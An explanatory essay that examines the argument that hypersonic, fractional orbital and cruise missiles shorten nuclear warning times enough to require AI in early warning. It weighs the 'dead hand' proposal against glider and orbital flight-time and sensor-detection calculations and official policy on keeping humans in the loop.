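# Hypersonic missiles, short warning times and the case for AI in nuclear early warning

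## The argument that shorter warning times require AI

Nuclear early warning systems use satellites, radars, computers and duty crews to detect a missile attack and report it to a country's leaders while they can still act. Some strategists argue that new weapons now leave people too little time to assess an attack, so machines must do it. They point above all to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The boldest advocates of this time-compression argument would also let a machine choose the response. The argument combines claims about missiles, procedure, strategy and software, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

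### From sensor to president

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, divides the work into three steps: detect, decide and direct. General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, described them to the Senate in March 2025. Detection relies on satellites, ground-based radars and intelligence. Infrared satellites can pick up a missile while its motor burns, because the exhaust is very hot. General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command told the same hearing that a missile is harder to follow once its motor cuts out and it coasts (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). He added that current American systems work best against traditional ballistic missiles and less well against newer types.

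Officers then have to judge whether the signals mean a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading. A secure conference connects the president with advisers and commanders. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a separate set of communications carries that order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The whole chain is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that NC3's designers have to meet two demands at once. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. A late warning puts the first demand at risk, and a false warning puts the second at risk.

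Writers on the subject often confuse three lengths of time. Flight time runs from launch to impact. Warning time runs from first detection to first impact, so it is always somewhat shorter, and it may be close to zero for a missile that radars do not detect until the end of its flight. Decision time is the part of the warning time left for the leader after subtracting the minutes needed for assessment, briefing and getting the order to the forces.

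The weapons in the debate differ in their paths as much as in their speed.

- An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket, usually land-based, that throws its warheads through space on a high, predictable arc to another continent.
- A submarine-launched ballistic missile follows the same kind of arc from a submarine, which can lie much closer to the target.
- A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a rocket up to speed, separates from it, and then glides and manoeuvres without an engine through the upper atmosphere.
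- A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down on a target before it has completed one circuit of the Earth.
- A subsonic cruise missile flies like a small pilotless jet, slower than sound and low enough for hills and the horizon to hide it from radar.
- A hypersonic cruise missile stays under power inside the atmosphere, with an air-breathing engine that holds it at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or more.

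Several hypersonic weapons are already in service. *Speed Over Certainty*, Carrey's essay for the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, lists Russia's Avangard and China's DF-ZF among the deployed systems and notes that Russia has fired Kinzhal and Zircon missiles in Ukraine. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle on a fractional orbital path.

A government that believes nuclear missiles are on the way has two broad choices. It can launch on warning, firing its own missiles on sensor evidence before the incoming warheads arrive, or it can ride out the attack and decide on retaliation afterwards. Riding out an attack requires forces that are expected to survive a first strike, above all submarines at sea. It also requires someone alive with the authority to order retaliation, and a working communications link to send the order.

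### Lowther and McGiffin's case

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, made the time-compression argument most clearly in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published that August. They note that Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Each time, the United States built new sensors and communications, and its officials remained confident that leaders could act soon enough. Lowther and McGiffin think that Russian and Chinese modernisation may end this run of successful adaptation. They quote Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who says a hypersonic cruise missile takes perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. They later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide.

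The two six-minute figures measure different things. Moore's is a flight time, so the president's decision time in the same attack would have to be shorter. Lowther and McGiffin do not show how either number was calculated. At Mach 5 a missile covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so Moore's figure fits a launch from a ship, submarine or aircraft near the coast, but not one from deep inside Russia. Lowther and McGiffin give no flight time for glide vehicles. They worry instead that a glide vehicle moving at close to Mach 20 can steer around defences and keep its target uncertain until the last seconds.

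Speed is also only part of their complaint. They name four Russian systems that might defeat the American command system before it can respond, but only the Avangard glide vehicle is hypersonic. Two of the others are cruise missiles, and the last is Poseidon, an underwater drone. The danger from these three comes from stealth and surprise rather than speed, and faster software can assess an attack only after a sensor has detected it.

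Their most serious point is that stealthy cruise missiles could arrive ahead of the main attack and destroy key parts of the command system. In peacetime the president has many channels to the forces, which planners call the thick line. After an attack, a thin line of hardened links remains, with much less capacity. If both fail before the president has decided, surviving submarines may never receive an order. On this reading, the president must decide before communications fail, which might be well before warheads land on missile silos.

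They propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the appropriate response from the approved options and direct the forces to carry it out. They accept that this goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, the semi-automatic "dead hand" of their title, because the American system would choose its response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

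They express their own doubts about the proposal. They observe that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice nuclear war this way. More modestly than their title implies, they suggest that AI may be best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a planned option, where it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree".

Before reaching AI they set out three other ways of escaping the problem, and find drawbacks in all of them.

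The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, so that the president could wait before responding. This would mean radically changing a modernisation plan that already stood at $494 billion over ten years, and accepting many American deaths, possible loss of the leadership and damage to the arsenal before any reply. The next option Lowther and McGiffin consider is pre-emption, in which better intelligence would show that an adversary was preparing to attack and the president would strike before the launch. They call this antithetical to American values, yet think it might be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. Finally, the United States could place cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts, leaving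 them only minutes of warning too, to frighten them into arms control. Lowther and McGiffin explain the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range land-based missiles in this way. If a country such as China refused to take part, a race for first-strike advantage would follow.

### The replies of 2019

The plan drew criticism within two weeks. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button and asked Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, about it. Horowitz raised three objections that are still part of the debate.

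One of Horowitz's objections was automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Field illustrates it with a study in which pilots said they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence of a fire. In simulators they acted on the warning alone, and afterwards they reported corroborating signs that had never appeared. An officer who trusts a warning system in the same way adds no real check to it. Horowitz also objected that no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so anyone training a warning algorithm must rely entirely on simulated attacks. The last objection was that a country that can strike back after an attack can "probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it can still retaliate even if it does not decide in time.

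Others rejected the idea too. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at Georgetown University that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", referring to nuclear command and control (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

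In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned the original article into a straw man. He wrote that its title was a deliberate provocation and that AI was one of four possible solutions to a problem that mattered more than any of them. His complaint is partly fair, because the article ends by leaving the choice of remedy open. But it also states that an AI system that detects, decides and directs might be necessary, so the critics did not invent the proposal.

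On the substance, Lowther replied that people make mistakes under stress and in groups, and that the United States has avoided disaster through layers of safeguards, without demanding perfection of any individual. He would hold AI to the same standard. He also refused to assume that the limits of AI in 2019 would still hold one, five or ten years later. That position has held up better than most forecasts of the period, but general progress in AI does not supply the missing records of real nuclear attacks to train on, and Lowther did not address Horowitz's point about training data. He answered the argument from survivable forces by saying that the new weapons threaten the command system and the other support that a second strike depends on. Horowitz and Lowther therefore disagree about whether an order could still get through after the first warheads or cruise missiles had landed.

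### Four premises

The time-compression argument needs all of the following to be true.

1. The new weapons cut warning time.
2. The time that remains is less than people need to assess an attack and decide.
3. The leader must decide before impact.
4. AI would assess an attack well enough for leaders to rely on it.

The claim that warning times are getting shorter draws the widest agreement, including from people who oppose the conclusion that AI is needed. Carrey accepts that half an hour of warning could soon become less than ten minutes, but sees this as a reason to return to arms control and to fear automation, which would leave even less time for human judgment. This agreement is not evidence that the claim is true, however. Whether a glide vehicle or an orbital weapon arrives with less warning than a ballistic missile depends on its speed, its path and the sensors used to detect it,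 and may differ from weapon to weapon.

The claim that people would not have enough time also assumes that computing takes up most of the available minutes. If most of them are spent waiting for radar to confirm a satellite detection, bringing officials into a conference or giving the president time to think, faster software would save little time. Lowther and McGiffin partly concede this when they expect only a small gain from AI as an assistant. They expect a larger gain from moving the president's deliberation entirely to before the crisis.

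Their own list of alternatives shows how much the argument depends on the need to decide before impact. A more robust second-strike capability removes that need. Pre-emption moves the decision to before the enemy's launch, when missile flight times hardly matter. For a country with many submarines at sea and a command system that can survive an attack, deciding before impact looks like a policy choice. A government has much better reason to see it as a necessity if its force is small and in known locations, or if it expects a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill its leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation.

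Lowther is right that a machine need not be perfectly reliable if the people it replaces are not. The machine has to be compared with trained crews working from the same sensor data in the same few minutes. The comparison also has to count both missed attacks and false alarms, because a designer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other.

### How much the machine would do

Even if all four premises held, "AI in early warning" could mean very different things. In the most modest version, AI helps crews sort data by flagging an odd track, merging reports from several sensors, or finding the relevant plan faster, and people check what it produces. A stronger version is machine-speed assessment, in which software judges whether a warning is real, and how serious it is, faster than people could check. The president still decides, but based on a judgment that nobody has had time to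 test. In the strongest version, a machine chooses the response, as in the system that Lowther and McGiffin described.

The modest version hardly depends on shorter warning times, unlike the two stronger versions, which require the claim that people cannot keep up. Better sorting of sensor data would be useful even if warning times had not changed since the 1970s. Automation of this general kind is also old. Another article in War on the Rocks, the magazine that published Lowther and McGiffin, points out that both Cold War powers built what then counted as advanced AI into their detection systems.

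American officials now defend the modest version. In the same March 2025 statement, Cotton wrote that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, "informing" means that people would stay in charge of assessment as well as launch, which would rule out machine-speed assessment too. Hays, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, also favours bringing AI into the command system, provided that humans keep meaningful control.

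None of these writers argues for letting a machine choose the response, and governments have moved to reject the idea. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as evidence of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Lowther and McGiffin had expected pressure in the opposite direction, because they thought Russia and China would have no moral scruples about automation and the United States would have to follow. A declaration is weak evidence of what a military will build, but this one counts against the idea that China was openly moving towards automated launch.

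Short-notice missile scenarios still appear in official arguments for AI, as in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives a later date for the meeting and describes the weapon as an ICBM. Officials say Amodei told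 them to call the company if it happened. Anthropic calls that account "patently false" and says it had agreed to missile defence uses.

Michael confirmed the scenario in a podcast interview, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and used this to argue for AI in Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. He said a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that letting a machine fire would carry little risk because the engagement would take place in space. His argument about short warning times concerns shooting down a missile. He did not propose that AI should assess an attack for the president or order retaliation, and his reason for calling the risk low would not apply to either.

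Asked about nuclear weapons during the same dispute, a senior defense official told reporters that policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that nobody was considering handing the decision to AI. This wording is narrower than Cotton's a year earlier because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. An unnamed official's reply to a newspaper does not prove that policy has changed, but Congress left a similar gap in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act's policy statement, as quoted by Hays, protects the validation of orders and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying them out, safeguards that apply after the president has decided. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, that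 having a human involved in the decision did not settle the matter, because the question was how far AI would shape what that human decided.

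## Flight calculations for hypersonic glide vehicles

Lowther and McGiffin gave no flight time for glide vehicles. Physicists outside government have calculated flight times, and their results are relevant to the first premise of the time-compression argument, that the new weapons cut warning time. The most detailed open model is in Tracy and Wright's *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021). It represents the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), a wedge-shaped glider weighing about a tonne, which the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested in 2010 and 2011. Controllers lost contact on both flights, so the data are incomplete, but analysts still treat the HTV-2 as the standard example of an intercontinental glider.

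### From boost to dive

For the first few minutes, a glider flies like a ballistic missile. A rocket carries it out of the atmosphere and burns out, then the glider separates and coasts under gravity. Tracy and Wright's simulation uses the Minotaur IV, a modified Peacekeeper ICBM that also launched the HTV-2.

An ICBM warhead coasts through space until it is close to its target, but a glider drops back into the upper atmosphere much earlier and uses lift to stop its fall and level off. During this pull-up, the simulated glider slows from 7.1 to 6.1 km per second. This 14 per cent loss is within the usual range of 10 to 20 per cent that Tracy, Wright and colleagues, in *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*, take from earlier studies. The pull-up ends 10.1 minutes after launch, when the glider is 3,100 km from its launch site and 49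 km up.

The glide vehicle covers the rest of the distance without power. Near the target it rolls upside down, so that lift pulls it towards the ground, and dives steeply through the dense lower air.

### Why gliding costs speed

A wing or wedge-shaped body holds itself up by pushing air downwards, and it also drags some air along with it. The upward force on the glider is lift, and the force holding it back is drag. Engineers measure a design's performance by its lift-to-drag ratio. A subsonic aircraft can reach 15 to 20. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, analysed Defense Department data from the HTV-2 flights and estimated a ratio of only 2.6, which Tracy and Wright adopted.

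Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, set out the physics in a form simple enough to check by hand. Part of a glider's weight needs no lift, because at such speeds the Earth's surface curves away beneath it, as it does beneath a satellite. Lift must support the remainder, and drag equals the lift divided by the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). The glider therefore slows at this rate:

deceleration = g × (1 − v²/vₑ²) ÷ (L/D)

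Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the glider's speed, and vₑ is the speed of a low orbit, about 7.9 km per second. At 6 km per second the glider slows by roughly 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km per second it slows about twice as quickly, because lift must now support most of its weight.

Adding up these losses gives the distance the glider covers while slowing from one speed to another. Slowing from 6 to 3 km per second takes a little under 6,000 km. The full simulation, which also tracks changes in altitude and air density, gives almost the same distance, 6,000 km.

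The glider also sinks as it slows, because it needs denser air to produce enough lift. Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider flies at 38 km when moving at Mach 10 and at 28 km at Mach 5.

A glider with a higher lift-to-drag ratio would lose less speed. According to Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1*, the HTV-2's designers had planned for a ratio of 3.5 to 4, but it achieved 2.6. Some theoretical designs reach six or more, but engineers have struggled since the 1950s to turn them into working vehicles. The conical glider that the United States has since developed for shorter ranges has an estimated ratio of about 2.2.

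### Flight times on the same rocket

To compare gliders with ballistic missiles fairly, Tracy and Wright modelled both on the Minotaur IV rocket. They calculated the ballistic missile's flight along two paths. The usual one, the minimum-energy trajectory, takes the warhead more than 1,000 km above the Earth and needs the least energy for a given range. On a depressed trajectory, the missile turns sharply towards the horizontal while its engines are still burning, so the warhead stays lower and travels a shorter path. This takes more energy, so the attacker needs a larger rocket or a lighter payload to cover the same distance. The warhead also re-enters at a shallow angle and loses much of its speed late in its flight.

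| Weapon and path | Distance | Launch to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, minimum-energy trajectory | Russia to the United States | about 30 minutes |
| Glider of the HTV-2 type | western Russia to the eastern United States | about 25 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, depressed trajectory, 500 kg payload | 8,500 km | about 21 minutes |

The distances and payloads in the table do not match exactly. The drag formula above gives the glider a flight time of about 28 minutes over 8,500 km. The ballistic missile in the last row carries a payload half the weight of the glider, although Tracy and Wright point out that a re-entry vehicle with a single modern nuclear warhead need not weigh more than 500 kg. When they assumed 1,000 kg for both weapons, the ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory was still faster at intercontinental range, and its lead grew with distance.

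Better aerodynamics would not close the gap. A glider with no drag that levelled off at the same point and speed as the simulated one would still need almost 25 minutes to cover 8,500 km, and much of that time would pass before the glide began.

A long-range glider thus arrives about five minutes sooner than an ICBM on its normal path. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory could save even more time, if the attacker accepted the drawbacks. Tracy and Wright show what such a missile could do, but not that Russia or China plans to attack this way. A defender who expects ordinary ICBM trajectories therefore does lose a few minutes to the glider, but this loss is far smaller than the fall to six minutes that Lowther and McGiffin feared.

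American officials have described a much larger reduction in flight time. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that a ballistic missile took roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, "depending on where it is launched from". Tracy and Wright object that the shorter time comes from launching closer to the target, and that a ballistic missile fired from a submarine at the same distance would save just as much time. Hyten's qualification makes his statement defensible, but the statement does not support the idea that gliding itself halves the flight time. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also states that a glide vehicle would not travel faster than a ballistic re-entry vehicle.

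Russia and China also have reason to want gliders because America's long-range interceptors work only above about 100 km, and a glider spends most of its flight far below that. Tracy and Wright think both countries probably see gliders as insurance against American missile defences. This would explain the investment even if gliders gave at least as much warning as the missiles the two countries already have.

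### What infrared satellites can detect

A 25-minute flight gives close to 25 minutes of warning only if a sensor detects the launch. The United States has two generations of infrared warning satellites: the Defense Support Program (DSP), first deployed in the 1970s, and its successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose first satellite was launched in 2011. An intercontinental glider needs the same large rocket as an ICBM, so its launch is just as conspicuous. The Congressional Research Service agrees that the United States would probably detect it.

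After the engine stops, a warhead coasting through space is usually colder than 300 kelvin (about room temperature), while friction and compressed air heat much of a glider's surface to well over 1,000 kelvin. An infrared satellite can therefore detect a glider in the middle of its flight more easily than a warhead.

Tracy and Wright calculated how bright a hypersonic glider would appear to early-warning satellites. They found that DSP satellites could detect a glider that starts its glide at 6 km per second for the first 19 minutes, which covers about three quarters of its maximum glide range. SBIRS satellites could follow it for almost the entire glide, until it slowed to about 1.6 km per second. The glider could then fly at most another 400 km forwards and 200 km to either side, so the area still at risk would be about the size of Pennsylvania.

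In *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, the aerospace engineers Candler and Leyva (2022) simulated the airflow around the same vehicle in detail and found mistakes in Tracy and Wright's temperature calculations. Those temperatures implied a nose angle of 5.5 degrees to the airflow, at which the lift-to-drag ratio would be only 0.4 and the vehicle could not hold its glide. The ratio is highest at about 14 degrees, where the upper surface is sheltered from the flow and stays cooler. Candler and Leyva also found that the heating formula Tracy and Wright used overestimated the temperature.

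The table shows how bright a glider flying at 6 km per second looks from above. It expresses brightness in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power radiated in a given direction.

| | Band used by DSP | Wider band used by SBIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated brightness needed for detection | 20 | 6 |
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | about 370 |
| Candler and Leyva | 2.95 | 22.1 |

By Candler and Leyva's figures, the older DSP satellites would miss the glider, but SBIRS would still detect it with a margin of nearly four to one. In a reply with the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted much of the new aerodynamic data but argued that their main conclusion still held because SBIRS is more capable and has satellites better placed to watch the far north. They conceded that a glider might become undetectable at a higher speed than they had first calculated, leaving more of the end of its flight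 unobserved. They added that an attacker could never be confident of escaping detection.

The size of the margin remains unsettled. Tracy and Wright pointed to an earlier simulation of the same vehicle by the Chinese researcher Qinglin Niu and colleagues, who used similar methods. At 5.4 km per second, Niu's group found a brightness of about 100 kilowatts per steradian in the SBIRS band, while Candler and Leyva found 18. The two groups assumed different altitudes, but that seems to explain only part of the gap. The lower figure is still three times the estimated threshold.

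Detecting a glider is easier than tracking it. The magazine Aerospace America reports that SBIRS was meant mainly to detect launches, not to follow missiles or warheads afterwards. Tracy and Wright judged tracking "likely feasible" based on the satellites' presumed precision and how quickly they return to the same spot. Their inference from published figures is reasonable, but nobody has publicly shown that SBIRS can continuously track a glider across an ocean.

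### The radar horizon

Radar is the sensor that gliders really do affect. A ground radar works along straight lines, apart from special over-the-horizon types, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. The distance at which an object comes into view follows from Pythagoras. Draw one line from the Earth's centre to the radar, one from the centre to the object, and one from the radar along the horizon to the object. They form a right-angled triangle, which gives:

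distance = √(2Rh + h²)

Ignoring atmospheric refraction, a ground radar can see an object at height h from up to √(2Rh + h²) away, where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. For a glider at 40 km, that distance is about 700 km. At 3 km per second, a plausible speed late in a long glide, the glider covers it in about four minutes. A ballistic warhead near the top of its arc, at 1,370 km, comes into view about 4,400 km away, with roughly half its flight still to come. A radar near the target might therefore detect an ICBM warhead 15 minutes before impact, but a glider only four or five minutes before.

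The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a similar comparison from the RAND Corporation for weapons with a range of 3,000 km. A radar on a smooth Earth would detect the ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and the glider about six.

Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* describes RAND's six minutes as the warning that leaders would have of a hypersonic attack, about a quarter of the warning of an ICBM strike. But the RAND figure is for ground radar alone, and satellites would have detected the launch much earlier. The comparison is also between a medium-range weapon and an intercontinental one. Rich Moore co-wrote the RAND study, and Lowther and McGiffin quoted his six-minute flight time for a cruise missile, so the same number has entered the debate with two meanings from closely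 related sources.

Radar can also detect ballistic warheads late. A warhead at a height of 200 km comes over the horizon about 1,600 km away, and at 7 km per second it covers that distance in a little under four minutes. Planners therefore faced a version of this problem with depressed trajectories before anyone deployed a glider.

Radars also do not have to be next to the target. One placed 2,000 km forward, under the glider's path, would detect the glider that much farther from the target. A glider might turn to avoid such a radar, but the detour would reduce its speed and range.

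Acton's 2015 article used its flight model to calculate tactical warning time, the interval between detecting an incoming weapon and its arrival, for the target of a boost-glide attack. That time depends heavily on the target country's sensors. The United States and Russia have had infrared satellites since the 1970s, so they would still get the first alert, though a glider's low path would delay confirmation. A country that relied on ground radar would lose most of its warning. Tracy and Wright noted that China was reportedly building its own satellites with Russian help.

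Late radar contact still matters to a country with satellites if its officers want a second sensor to confirm an attack before they trust the first. American practice calls for confirmation by sensors that use different physics, which is known as dual phenomenology. Radar can confirm an ICBM attack around the middle of the flight, but with a glider the confirmation may come too late to be of much use to a president who means to act before impact, and faster software cannot recover the lost time.

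### A target that stays uncertain

A ballistic warhead's destination is easy to predict once its engine has stopped, because it then follows an arc set by gravity. A glider can turn by rolling to one side so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. Less lift then holds it up, so it sinks into thicker air and slows down faster. Wright and Tracy stress that a large turn in mid-flight can greatly reduce a glider's speed and range. Even a modest turn, though, can change which city or missile field the weapon reaches.

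The Congressional Research Service therefore distinguishes between detecting a glider's launch, which it expects the United States to manage, and predicting its path, which it says the United States could not do. A president might learn within minutes that an attack had begun but not find out until much later whether it was aimed at Washington, missile silos or an ally, a serious delay for someone who fears a decapitation strike.

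The uncertainty about a glider's target shrinks during the flight. By the drag formula, a glider at 6 km per second can travel roughly another 7,000 km before it falls below hypersonic speed, but one at 3 km per second can travel only about 1,000 km. By the time a radar near the target detects the glider, it can no longer reach many of the places it could have hit at the start.

Calculating which places remain at risk from a glider takes little computing power. Tracy, Wright and colleagues have put a glider simulator on a public website. It solves six equations of motion from a few inputs, including the glider's speed and heading, and draws the threatened area on a map. A warning crew would need accurate, frequent measurements of the same inputs. AI might help in a modest way by extracting a faint track from noisy satellite data, but having a sensor in the right place is the harder problem.

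Some ballistic missiles also create this uncertainty, but to a lesser degree. A manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle follows a ballistic arc for most of its flight and steers only as it comes down, but it can still shift its aim by hundreds of kilometres. Wright and Tracy compared such vehicles with gliders at ranges up to a few thousand kilometres and found that in many cases the re-entry vehicles performed better. However, they cannot turn much in mid-flight, so a defender can narrow down the target area earlier than with a glider.

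### Satellites built for tracking

Space-based sensors designed to track gliders in flight could close the gap between launch detection and radar contact. The Missile Defense Agency put two experimental tracking satellites into low orbit in 2009 as the Space Tracking and Surveillance System. *Analysis of signal-to-noise ratio for space-based infrared detection* estimates that these sensors would detect an intercontinental glider with a signal-to-noise ratio of between 1,000 and 100,000, and that they need a ratio of only about 3 to track an object and about 30 to recognise it. If these estimates are even roughly right, the number of satellites limits tracking, not the faintness of the glider.

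The Pentagon and Congress began a larger effort in 2018 out of concern about Chinese hypersonic weapons. Its best-known product is the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS), whose first two prototypes reached orbit in February 2024. Wright and Tracy described the full proposal as many hundreds of satellites in low orbit and others higher up, and expected the system to be difficult and expensive to build and maintain.

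They also doubted that missile defence needed tracking satellites. They pointed to a Missile Defense Agency animation in which ships' radars detect approaching gliders early enough for interceptors to engage them, and concluded that better interceptors should come first. That argument applies to defending a fleet or a small area against shorter-range gliders. The satellites could still be useful for nuclear warning, where the aim is to show leaders what is coming long before any local radar could.

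The gap remained in March 2025, a year after the HBTSS launch, when General Whiting told the Senate about the weakness against newer missiles. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still wrote that the United States would be unable to predict a glider's flight path. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* describes research that might help. A glider leaves a wake of hot gas and eroded surface material, and chemical reactions in the wake may give off light at wavelengths that new sensors could detect.

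### The proponents' reply

Those who see hypersonic weapons as a serious new threat to warning argue that they are hard to detect and track, as well as fast. The Mitchell Institute (2022), which studies air and space power, argues that Russia and China have developed several long-range missiles, including gliders and low-flying supersonic cruise missiles, specifically to evade SBIRS and older American sensors. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in 2020 that hypersonic targets were at least 20 times dimmer than those the United States could track.

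Tracy and Wright answer that Griffin was comparing a glider with a rocket plume. A plume gives off more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian, so something 20 times dimmer can still be well above the detection threshold. This answers the claim that existing satellites cannot detect a glider, but is weaker against the claim that they cannot track one well enough for leaders to know where it is going. On that point, the Congressional Research Service also supports the Mitchell Institute's case for new satellites.

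Tracy and Wright also suggest that Pentagon officials presented a misleading picture of gliders to win funding for them. Candler and Leyva reject this explanation. The calculated flight times do not depend on the officials' motives.

Open models have to estimate the sensitivity of American satellites, because nobody outside government knows the exact figures. Tracy and Wright inferred DSP's sensitivity from its performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and took the SBIRS figure from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical system with similar features. Classified software may let the sensors detect more than these estimates suggest, or large numbers of false signals may make the sensors less useful in practice.

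The gliders are just as uncertain, because Tracy and Wright modelled an American test vehicle and the capabilities of Russia's Avangard are not public. Designers can also try to make a glider less visible. In *Aerodynamic-infrared integrated stealth design method of hypersonic glide vehicles*, Feng, Long and Bai start from a shape like the HTV-2's and vary features such as the roundness of the nose and how strongly the surface radiates heat, looking for the best compromise between flight performance and infrared brightness. If this worked, SBIRS would lose the glider sooner, but it would not hide the rocket that launches the glider or shorten the flight.

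## Flight calculations for fractional orbital weapons and cruise missiles

Fractional orbital weapons and cruise missiles give the time-compression argument firmer physical support than gliders do, because some of them could leave a president only minutes between the first sign of an attack and the first explosion. Depending on the weapon, warning may be short because the missile arrives quickly, because it flies for hours where no sensor can detect it, or because sensors detect it but everyone takes it for something harmless. The potential benefit of faster software depends on the cause.

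### A low path at orbital speed

A fractional orbital weapon follows the curve of the Earth at a low, steady height until a small rocket, the deorbit booster, pushes it down towards its target. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) calculated how much time this saves on a 7,500 km path from western Russia to the eastern United States. David Wright also co-wrote the glider studies with Cameron Tracy, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

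| Path | Greatest height | Speed needed | Launch to impact | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (minimum-energy) trajectory | 1,370 km | 6.3 km per second | about 30 minutes | 100% |
| Depressed trajectory | about 300 km | 7.2 km per second | about 21 minutes | 80% |
| Fractional orbit | 120 km | 7.8 km per second | about 18.5 minutes | 45%, including the deorbit booster |

The times are easy to check roughly by hand. An object in a 120 km orbit travels at 7.8 km per second, so it passes over 7,500 km of ground in a little more than 16 minutes. Launch and descent account for the rest of the flight time.

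A depressed trajectory would save nine of the eleven and a half minutes that the fractional orbit saves, and it would sacrifice much less payload because the missile need not reach orbit. An ordinary ICBM flown low is therefore nearly as much of a concern as the orbital weapon if the concern is short flight time.

Satellites would detect the rocket's exhaust about a minute after launch, as with any ICBM. If earlier tests or intelligence had linked that type of rocket to orbital weapons, officers could alert the president as quickly as they would for an ICBM. But the time left for leaders to move to safety or choose a response would fall from roughly 20 minutes to 10.

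Radar would also confirm the attack later. Early-warning radars can detect a warhead on a normal trajectory from 4,000 to 5,000 km away, but the horizon would hide a weapon at an altitude of 120 km until it was perhaps 1,000 km away. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radar contact comes about five minutes before impact. Officers could not predict the target accurately until the deorbit booster had finished burning, which might be two minutes before impact. American doctrine requires dual phenomenology, meaning detection by two different types of sensor, before the president can launch silo-based missiles on warning, so late radar contact limits how early the president could give that order.

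This real shortage of time comes closer than the glider does to the danger that Lowther and McGiffin described. Wright and Fetter judge that the United States could still launch a response, so an attacker could not be confident of preventing one. The minutes are lost because the weapon takes a shorter path and stays below the horizon longer, and computing can change neither. A supporter of the time-compression argument could fairly reply that any minute saved elsewhere in the process would then matter more.

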